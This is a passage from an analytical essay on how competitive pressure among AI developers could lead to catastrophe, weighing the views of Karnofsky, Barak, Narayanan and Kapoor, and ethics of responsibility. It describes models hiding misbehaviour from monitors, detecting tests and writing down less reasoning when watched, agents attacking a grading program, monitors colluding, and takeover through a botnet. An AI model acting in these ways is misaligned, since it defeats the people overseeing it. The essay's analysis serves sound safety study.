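Meanwhile, two colleagues at an AI company keep arguing about whether to build a model ten times as big, which one of them wants and the other fears. The worried one asks for a delay, then for government regulation, then for better security against foreign spies, and finally for a bigger safety budget. The other refuses each time because a rival or another country would catch up. The colleague who refuses isn't malicious and used to worry about AI taking over too, but now has a chart on which incidents have almost disappeared. As on the Challenger call, the two disagree about whether to require proof that the risk is low or proof that it is high.

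Social pressure explains most of the middle of the story and none of the end:

| Step | Part played by social pressure | Technical claim it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Companies patch early faults | Customers and bad publicity reward quick fixes | Nothing controversial |
| Models hide misbehaviour | A falling number of incidents is a welcome reason to carry on | Training can teach a model to avoid detection |
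| Companies build bigger models anyway | Nearly all of it, through fear of rivals and other countries | Bigger models are more capable |
| AI spreads through business and government | Organisations don't want to fall behind | Models seem reliable enough to use |
| Warnings change little | Many people have reasons to explain them away | Nobody can reliably read a model's goals, and progress outruns diagnosis |
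| People lose control | None | AI systems have goals of their own and can overpower people |

The answer depends heavily on whether models learn to hide their misbehavior. Suppose models misbehave 100 times a month and staff catch 80 cases. After retraining, staff catch eight. That drop could mean that the models now misbehave only ten times a month and staff still catch 80% of cases, or that they still misbehave 100 times and staff catch only 8%. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who hid his drug use better than other riders and so seemed unusually clean while officials were catching them. Staff could plant known faults to see how many they catch, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a capable model is hiding.

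If models don't learn to hide, the colleague with the chart is right, and competitive pressure produces worse products and perhaps some serious accidents. If they do learn to hide, pressure makes it much harder to stop and find out that they have. Even an unhurried developer with no rivals might misread the chart, so pressure isn't necessary for this disaster either. Karnofsky says his case for worrying about misalignment isn't "anywhere near watertight", and that rewarding good behaviour might simply produce well-behaved AI.

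Companies could build AI more carefully. For example, one program could propose a plan, a person could approve it, another program could carry it out, and independent software could measure the result. When a reader suggested something similar, Karnofsky agreed that it might help but thought it would be slower than giving an AI a goal and a web browser. Companies have to take the extra trouble while AI is unreliable, because they need usable results, but they will be constantly tempted to skip the checks once it nearly always seems to work. This temptation best connects the social and technical halves of his story, because companies may not use a solution even if one exists.

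Karnofsky also describes disasters that don't involve misalignment. A dictatorship could steal an advanced model and use it to make its rule permanent, or companies could sell AI to anyone who pays, including people who use it to design weapons that nobody can defend against. Pressure contributes to these disasters by weakening security and making companies careless about whom they sell to. Somebody who finds misaligned AI far-fetched still has to consider whether obedient AI could be powerful enough to make these disasters possible.

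### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on the blog Windows on Theory in July 2026. In it, he considers how a failure might look in hindsight. He is fairly optimistic, but if things do go very badly, his best guess is a "hot mess", in which many smaller troubles add up, rather than a single cause. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

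In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and bars new models from general release, so only AI companies and the security services can use the best ones. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one country believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

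Barak's story doesn't require AI systems with secret goals. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they cheat on a task, misread it or break obvious rules to finish it, but don't pretend to do one job while pursuing an unrelated plan. If this remains true, developers can use AI to monitor AI, and more monitors will catch more faults. In Karnofsky's story, extra monitors might not help, because they could be hiding things too. Barak agrees that monitors would be useless if they all colluded, and says nobody can rule out such scheming in more capable models.

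The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly supports Barak. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that OpenAI's agents tried to break into the program grading them, a goal closely related to their task. But about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). So models can work together on something forbidden without sharing a long-term plan. The attack doesn't show that monitors would join in, since a monitor has a different job.

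Barak and Karnofsky also disagree about wide deployment. In Karnofsky's story, it is a step towards losing control. Barak thinks it has helped people understand the risks so far, and he worries more about models that stay inside companies and governments, where failures can go unnoticed. In his example, one of the most damaging decisions is a cautious one, the ban on general release. If he is right, pressure can also cause a disaster by leading people to take the wrong precautions, which the argument's last premise leaves out.

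### Five checks and one deadline

Whether hidden faults reach the public also depends on how many checks they have to get past. Suppose a developer runs five independent checks, and each misses 10% of serious flaws. A flaw gets through only if all five miss it, which happens to 1 in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If pressure triples each miss rate to 30%, 243 in 100,000 get through, which is 243 times as many.

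In Rasmussen's account of drift, one team could let its check slip while the others held. But a launch date usually affects every team at once, and then the checks are no longer independent. Suppose that in one release out of 100, the deadline is so tight that all five checks are worthless, while in the other 99 each still misses only 10% of flaws. Each check then misses 10.9% on average, so an inspector who looked only at the averages would see almost no change. But about 1,000 flaws in 100,000 now get through all five checks, nearly all of them in the rushed release.

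| Situation | Average miss rate of each check | Serious flaws that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Every check always under pressure | 30% | 243 in 100,000 |
| All five checks fail together in 1% of releases | 10.9% | About 1,000 in 100,000 |

Checks can fail together for other reasons too. All five teams may test the same unfinished version of a model or use the same AI system to analyse the results. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass all five checks. The remedy is to make the checks less alike, for instance by having outsiders who aren't bound by the launch date run one of them. A sixth check with the same deadline might catch very little that the others miss.

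The numbers are invented, and a serious flaw isn't a catastrophe. Car makers miss serious flaws too, and then they recall the cars.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI will remain much more like cars than the last premise implies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades. They accept that competition often makes companies less safe, and they call such races historically "extremely common", with examples from steamboats, mining and meatpacking. So they could accept most of the social dynamics argument and still reject its conclusion.

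Their main reason is that new technology affects the world only when people use it, and adopting it takes much longer than inventing it. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 kinds of software used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals' experience with a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why adoption is slow. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,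 but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

They also expect people to keep control because people will give an AI system more responsibility only after it has done well with less. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Companies can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Badly controlled AI also makes too many errors to make business sense. A February 2026 paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and a colleague supports this part of their case. It recommends measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

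When companies still cut corners, Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate each industry separately. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm and because regulators were slow to act. They leave out military AI.

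This is a strong argument that customers won't cause a sudden disaster. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system has that long to find its faults. The argument is weaker against the dangers Karnofsky describes, because a deceptive system would earn trust by behaving well in small jobs. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, whose daughters acted lovingly until he gave them his kingdom. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem and that better AI also helps to detect it. That may be true, but they don't show that detection will improve as fast as deception.

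A bigger difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect harm mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But in the 2026 testing incidents, models caused trouble before any customer had them. AI companies also adopt their own models far faster than hospitals adopt AI, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that very fast adoption would make regulation harder and that people should track it. Their remedy of regulating by industry could also work for AI companies if governments treated training and testing frontier models as a dangerous industry in its own right.

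Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question, not that the risk is very unlikely. They give the example of an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. A risk can be speculative in this sense and still be worth a lot of effort to investigate.

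*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up published in May 2026, recommends building resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. If they stay reluctant, society may be unprepared for an AI accident it could have coped with. A reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that people like the original essay mainly because they want it to be true. That might explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

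### Surviving without much preparation

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky himself argues that people might avoid an AI takeover even if safety research hardly grew and produced no surprising breakthroughs. This is another reason to doubt that carelessness must end in disaster.

He thinks AI at about human level could be easy to align. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing may already have a good idea of what its supervisors want, and a little more training might be enough to make it do what they want. Companies also have selfish reasons to take simple precautions, such as avoiding lawsuits. They could train some AI systems to find faults in others, or search hard for situations where a model behaves badly. If well-behaved systems outnumbered dangerous ones, people could use them to improve security and safety research.

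Karnofsky points out that most successful projects look messy up close. He compares poor safety work to a bed net with holes in it, which may still keep out enough mosquitoes to prevent malaria. This is a good reason not to conclude that everyone will die just because people cut corners. In the example of five checks, the checks stop 99% of serious flaws even in the worst row.

But the essay is less reassuring than it first seems. Karnofsky claims only that the chance of avoiding a takeover in such a badly prepared world is above 10%, and he says he isn't trying to make anyone relax. His optimism was also based partly on how developers trained models in early 2023, with very little reinforcement learning. He expected training to change for the worse, and developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more, which gives models more opportunities to earn rewards by cheating.

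Karnofsky's view also gives ordinary pressure an important role. He thinks we are probably somewhere between certain disaster and easy safety, where small differences in care matter most. A few weeks of testing would matter little or not at all if disaster were certain or safety were easy.

### When would pressure decide the outcome?

Pressure can turn a safe outcome into a catastrophe only if more careful work could have prevented the disaster and people can't fix the mistake afterwards. They might be unable to fix it because the error can't be undone, because the warning signs are too weak to act on, or because AI changes faster than people can correct it. Weak warnings and fast progress are dangerous mainly when they lead to a permanent error.

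#### Errors that can't be undone

None of the testing incidents reported in 2026 caused large-scale, irreversible harm. Companies stopped the models involved and changed their procedures. This counts against the idea that any escape by an AI system must be a catastrophe, though these systems were weaker than those Karnofsky has in mind.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei wrote in September that a slightly more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could take over the internet within "6 to 12 months" through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This is one chief executive's forecast, and even a botnet that lasted for months might not be permanent. Stolen model weights are a clearer example of permanent harm, because nobody can recall a copy once a thief has it. Pressure could easily contribute to a theft, since security work takes time and rarely impresses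 customers.

#### Weak warning signs

The warnings in 2026 were hard to miss once people knew about them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, which is a better response than Karnofsky imagined. But people often learned the facts late. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions two more incidents, in May and June, that became known only after the July attack, and warns that European reporting rules may miss similar cases.

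Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could detect tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a second-hand account from an organisation that favours slowing down, and an inconclusive test doesn't mean a model is dangerous. But the release is close to what the argument predicts, since a developer under less pressure could have waited for better tests.

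AI may not yet be a reliable substitute for human checkers. MINT Lab notes that when investigators used AI agents to go through the records of the July attack, the agents repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident in their conclusions.

#### Progress faster than correction

Barak models self-improving AI as a process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks as each system helps build the next. He thinks it is very unlikely to stay exactly level. Suppose careful work reduces misalignment by 10% with each generation. After ten generations, about 35% of it would remain. If a hurried developer instead let misalignment grow by 10% each time, it would reach about 2.6 times its original level. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure misalignment with a single number, but the example shows how a modest difference in care could decide the outcome if it is repeated often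 enough.

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is fairly good. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). That is OpenAI's own measure, and more work doesn't always mean more progress. But *At a glance*, the list of important essays on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, includes one from August 2026 arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research.

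Senior people in the industry think that society isn't keeping up. Cawley (2026) reports in *No one is prepared for the consequences* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody is prepared for the consequences of such a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Meta's chief AI officer has warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and has called on the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reasonably complains that journalists rarely question the basis of such warnings and assume that the people who make the technology must know best. The warnings are good evidence of what insiders believe, but neither insiders nor outsiders can observe a future loss of control.

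It would be more informative to compare how long developers take to understand and fix a fault with how long they take to train the next model. For example, if Anthropic had needed four months to diagnose a fault in an earlier model, all three models it finished training between July and October could have inherited it.

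## Is it structure or self-interest, and who is responsible?

Evidence of haste can't establish the social dynamics argument's claim about motives, because three other explanations also fit a rushed launch. The people in charge may want money and status. They may sincerely think the risk is small or the benefits justify it. Or they may talk about danger because it helps them sell products or shape the law.

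The four explanations predict different behaviour in other situations:

| Explanation | If rivals slowed down and outsiders confirmed it | If the company were far ahead | What insiders would say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on well-meaning people | It would slow down too | It would use the lead for safety work | They are worried and feel stuck |
| Money and ambition | It would try to take the lead | It would sell as much as it could | They want to win |
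| Belief that the risk is small or worth taking | It would carry on as before | It would carry on as before | They aren't very worried |
| Safety talk as a tactic | It would praise the slowdown and carry on | It would advertise the danger and sell the product | They don't believe their own warnings |

Several developers paused some work in 2026, but outsiders could confirm very little of it, so nobody has yet seen a proper test of how a company responds when its rivals slow down. The available evidence is mostly what companies did when they were ahead and what insiders have said.

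### Money and ambition

When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that the offering could value the company at $2 trillion. At that price, an employee's 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million. A safety decision that cut the share price by 5% would cost that employee $1 million, which is enough to influence even people who aren't especially greedy.

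The self-interest explanation overlaps with the structural one because competitive pressure is also partly about money. A company under pressure wants enough revenue to keep up, whereas an ambitious one wants more even when nobody is close behind. Anthropic delayed Mythos for four months when, by Amodei's account, the company was well ahead. That fits pressure better than greed, although holding back a powerful model also attracts publicity.

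Other evidence is less flattering to Anthropic. Olson writes that the company doesn't appear to have many more safety staff than its rivals, and that it refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. Competition is hard to blame for that refusal unless the tests would have delayed a launch, and Olson doesn't report the company's reason.

Staff equity is more useful for judging the motives of people who leave than of those who stay. Coxon resigned two months before he would have owned his shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. His colleagues who stayed may have done so for the money, out of distrust of Anthropic's rivals, or both. A better test may come soon, because employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares. If money is keeping worried people at Anthropic, more of them should leave once they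 can sell, but that date should matter much less if they stay because they think a rival would do worse.

### A small risk, or one worth taking

Olson also quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of Replit, which uses Anthropic's models in its coding product. Masad doesn't think an "intelligence explosion" is as real as people at Anthropic believe, and he expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared fears of extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who think like this would build AI about as quickly without any rivals, so competition isn't forcing them to, and they have little reason to want binding limits.

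This explanation fits Anthropic badly, given what Hubinger and Carlsmith have said about the risk. It may fit some people at OpenAI better, if Coxon was right that staff there hadn't grasped how much was at stake.

One developer's sincere optimism can also put competitive pressure on others. Suppose four of five developers are worried and the fifth thinks the danger is imaginary. The fifth goes at full speed, so the other four have a rival that won't slow down. The structural explanation would then apply to the four worried companies but not to the one that keeps the race going.

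### Safety talk as a tactic

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies get the rules to work in their favour. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He was answering a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

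To see how this strategy could work, suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion would spend less than 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25%. But a law that exempted small companies would not put them at this disadvantage, so the accusation depends on who would have to comply with the laws Anthropic supports.

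Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a statement about the company's work with the government, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic again called for a national standard. Such a standard would spare start-ups from following many different state laws, so supporting it seems inconsistent with trying to burden them with state regulation. However, big companies often prefer a single rule for their own convenience. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

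Replies from the accused and their supporters can't settle much. Better evidence is that people with no reason to flatter Anthropic think its fear is real. Albergotti, a journalist who has spent years judging corporate claims, wrote that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and saw a real disagreement between Sacks and Clark about the technology. In his account, Sacks expects gradual improvement because AI still fails at simple tasks and needs supervision, while Clark thinks it may learn to improve itself. Even Liron Shapira, who considers Anthropic hypocritical, agreed that its employees are genuinely concerned.

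Hubinger's public reply to Coxon is also poor advertising. But sincere warnings can still be good for business. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic presents Claude to companies as the safer choice.

### Why motives are hard to establish

Suppose an engineer would stay at Anthropic for her shares even if she didn't believe in its mission, and would stay for the mission even if she had no shares. There may then be no answer to which is her real motive. Money can also influence what she believes. If she owns $20 million in shares, she has a strong incentive to find the replaceability argument convincing, and she may come to believe it sincerely.

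This bias can affect more than one belief. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* suggests that most people without a financial stake in an AI company would share its scepticism about the industry's claims. If so, insiders probably overrate how powerful AI will become, which could lead them to exaggerate the danger as well as the benefits.

Good intentions are hard to verify because people without them can say the same things. Suppose outsiders think a company has a 60% chance of being sincere about safety. A sincere company would publish a statement of concern 95% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time. After reading the statement, outsiders should raise their estimate only to 64%. If the company instead accepts a painful six-month delay, which 30% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would do, the estimate should rise to 90%. These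 numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that most of the restraint in 2026 required fairly little sacrifice.

Olson mainly objects to Anthropic's reasoning, which she calls unfalsifiable and circular. In June 2026, the company wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Olson replies that under this logic nothing could make Anthropic stop. She also wrote that Anthropic was "simply not slowing down", which became less true when it delayed pretraining that autumn.

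The delay doesn't fully answer her objection. Anthropic's reasoning isn't strictly unfalsifiable, because it calls for stopping if its rivals stop too. But as long as Anthropic judges whether they have stopped, it can always find the evidence inadequate. Olson also asks why an intelligence explosion would be safer if it started at Anthropic. Amodei has talked about becoming "the preeminent company" and pulling the rest of the industry along. That might explain how Anthropic could influence other companies, but not how it would control a system that was rapidly improving itself.

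Pressure fits more of what is publicly known about Anthropic than any other single explanation, mainly because so many insiders describe both the fear and the race. It is much harder to say how far money has affected their judgement, since they may not know themselves.

### The problem of many hands

Suppose the model in the invented meeting later causes a disaster that kills thousands of people. The head of safety had asked for more time, the chief executive had followed the company's release rules, and the product lead had kept to a date the board had approved. All of them contributed, but it seems unfair to blame any one of them for the deaths.

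The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He rejected two common answers. One is to blame whoever is in charge, but leaders don't fully control their subordinates, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the paper. The other is to blame the whole organisation, but that treats the employee who objected the same as the one who ignored her.

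Thompson's own answer is that individuals are responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped to cause it, and if they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Much then depends on which excuses we accept. He goes through the main ones again in *Designing Responsibility* (2017):

- **"Someone else would have done it."** If this clears one person, it also clears the replacement, and the replacement's replacement, until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else been ready to do the same.
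- **"I didn't know."** An executive doesn't have to foresee the exact mistake. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were likely. Thompson's example is that strong incentives to finish a job quickly make it more likely that people will compromise on safety.
- **"I had no choice."** Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, still makes a choice. We should judge him by the alternatives he really had.

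Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused all the damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but it is easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. For an AI company, the equivalent might be to ask who decided that three weeks of missing tests didn't matter.

He accepts that this leaves some responsibility unassigned, because the individual mistakes may add up to much less than the disaster. He would therefore put particular people in charge of finding and correcting flaws in the organisation before the next failure. They would need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because overseers often learn the most from colleagues they have come to depend on.

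Later writers disagree about how much responsibility is left over. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible for something that none of its members is responsible for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are drawn too quickly. They also distinguish cases where nobody is responsible from cases of fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The invented company looks like a case of fragmented responsibility. For example, the chief executive is responsible for keeping the launch date, and the head of safety is responsible for how clearly she explained what the odd result might mean.

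*Who Is Responsible* sets out a much harsher position, on which everyone who throws a stone at a victim is fully responsible for the murder, and so is each of a million people who knowingly kill someone by each dropping a grain of sand. AI developers don't knowingly join in a killing, so the position doesn't apply to them directly. But an employee who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe is knowingly helping to take that chance, and on this view would be fully responsible for taking it, however many colleagues helped.

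### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the individual's excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country didn't do this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover thought this argument was very hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. He first dealt with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

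In Glover's best-known case, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, so this time "each takes one bean from each plate" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry just as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

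Suppose 1,000 engineers together bring a dangerous AI system forward by 100 days. By Glover's principle, each has brought it forward by about two and a half hours. *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from a Pomona College ethics course, records a student's objection that such a small share may not make anyone's conduct wrong. Everyone in Los Angeles, for instance, adds a little to its air pollution. Another student thought Glover wanted to show only that people cause harm more often than they realise.

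The principle doesn't answer the scientist, though, because his excuse is about being replaced. If an engineer's replacement would have done 95% as much, her net effect falls from two and a half hours to about seven minutes. Glover's reply is that the scientist has left out the side effects:

- If he refuses, he can look for more useful work. The person who takes the weapons job instead might not have chosen anything as useful.
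- Refusing on principle may change what his colleagues think of the research. An applicant who simply fails to get the job has no such influence.
- He can criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he accepts a job he disapproves of, he may get used to deceiving people or lose his self-respect.

Some side effects reinforce themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Glover calls these effects spirals. They can also be good, as when one employee's signature on a public letter makes it easier for the next to sign.

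Glover admits that side effects don't always defeat the excuse. A scientist nobody listens to, with a large family and almost no chance of other work, might be right to take the job. The excuse is weaker for many frontier AI researchers than for most people, because other employers want them and the press reports their resignations.

Another response is to refuse to take part, whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to help spread them. The legal philosopher John Gardner likewise says that part of morality concerns our own participation in wrongs that other people will commit anyway. Glover distrusts this principle because someone else often suffers so that we can avoid complicity. His criticism would apply to a safety researcher who resigned knowing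 that the next model would be more dangerous without her, but not to Zarkesh, who left partly because he was no longer confident that the company was doing good.

An excuse also differs from a justification. People who say "someone else would have done it" are offering an excuse, while people who say "someone else would have done worse" are claiming that they were right to take part. According to Wikisum, Thompson thought such a justification could be acceptable and gave the example of Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. AI developers mostly rely on this second claim, which is true only if whoever replaced them would do worse.

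### Does pressure excuse anyone?

An explanation identifies what led people to act as they did, and an excuse reduces the blame they deserve. A single fact can be both. If a manager orders an engineer to work a 16-hour day and she misses a fault at the end of it, her exhaustion explains the mistake and largely excuses her, but it doesn't excuse the manager.

Understanding a pressure can even make someone more responsible for giving in to it. If a chief executive has publicly warned that racing makes developers careless and his own company becomes careless, then by Thompson's standard he should have expected such mistakes and taken precautions.

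Glover warns against confusing judgements of people with judgements of actions. We can admire someone's honesty or courage and still think she made the wrong decision. So the first premise of the social dynamics argument, that most people in AI want a safe outcome, could be true even if many of their decisions were indefensible.

Chief executives generally have less of an excuse than their staff because they have more alternatives. A chief executive can move a launch date, change what employees get promoted for, or call a rival. An engineer who has to finish a test by Thursday can ask for more time, object in writing or resign. If she objects and the company launches anyway, she has done most of what she could. Executives are also under pressure from investors and competitors, but they have a lot of influence over how much of it reaches everyone else. Executives who blame the competition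 also add to the pressure on their rivals, who can then give the same excuse.

The division isn't sharp. A senior researcher whom rivals would love to hire may have more power to slow a launch than a junior manager. Staff can also do more together than alone, so having little influence on her own excuses an employee less if 500 colleagues would join her.

### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic discusses its own constraints in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It calls its strategy a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It also says that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science are part of a "non-ideal environment"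 that shapes its efforts to do right by Claude and by the rest of the world.

Anthropic then adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." It also apologises to Claude if Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) and Anthropic is contributing unnecessarily to harm that Claude experiences. The passage is in a section on Claude's wellbeing, parts of which Carlsmith wrote, and it resembles the views he expressed when he joined the company.

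Anthropic describes a constraint without using it as an excuse, as Thompson would want. Elsewhere in the document, it acknowledges that many good and reasonable people disagree with its strategy, and that its commercial incentives might affect the traits it gives Claude. It also says it would want to know if Claude did not want to work for Anthropic, but would have to balance any changes against its commercial strategy.

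The obvious objection is that Anthropic loses very little by writing this apology. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for whoever was actually responsible. The apology also covers only unnecessary costs, so it wouldn't cover a cost that Anthropic decided competition had made necessary.

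Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* describes two opposite complaints about the constitution, that it is absurd and unnecessary and that it doesn't go far enough. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with publishing potentially embarrassing points, such as the general priority of its own interests over those of users, but thinks its transparency could have been more meaningful.

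Anthropic's admission has some value because critics can quote it whenever the company says it had no choice. Anthropic has also made some concrete commitments to Claude, such as preserving the weights of the models it has released. But these commitments are small compared with the commercial decisions the passage is about.

Thompson criticised the 9/11 Commission for a similar reason. Its report said that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so nobody redesigning the agencies could tell which jobs to change. Anthropic likewise names competition and lack of time, but doesn't identify any decision that these pressures changed or the person who made it.

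## What could relieve the pressure?

Some of the pressure on AI developers comes from their own deadlines and habits, which managers could change without anyone's permission, for example by giving a tired team another month. The rest comes from what other companies and countries might do, which a developer can't control alone. To relieve that pressure, developers need either an agreement they can trust or a government with authority over all of them.

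### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,171 signatures. It warns that automated AI research could make models more capable faster than people learn to understand or control them. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They left open whether to use those tools to slow it down.

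Amodei and Pachocki both signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. People this senior could have slowed their own companies at least a little, so it seems odd that they appealed to Washington. They say the reason is that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

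This is close to the social dynamics argument, made by the people it describes. It is also convenient for them, because an executive who believes only a government can solve the problem has a reason to carry on until one does. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He also thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge has some value in an assurance game, where a developer will be careful only if it expects its rivals to be careful too, although signing the statement committed nobody to anything.

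The statement doesn't describe the tools, but developers would at least need a way to measure how far a model had advanced and a way for outsiders to check the result. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each made more detailed suggestions.

### Pachocki's limit on prediction

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose it gives the next three tokens, as they actually turn out, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. To score it:

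1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22.
2. Average them to get the log-perplexity, 0.77.
3. Raise e to that power to get the perplexity, 2.15. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the second token 30% instead of 25% would have a log-perplexity of 0.71.

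OpenAI tests its models on part of its own code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities, though he doesn't know which, at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

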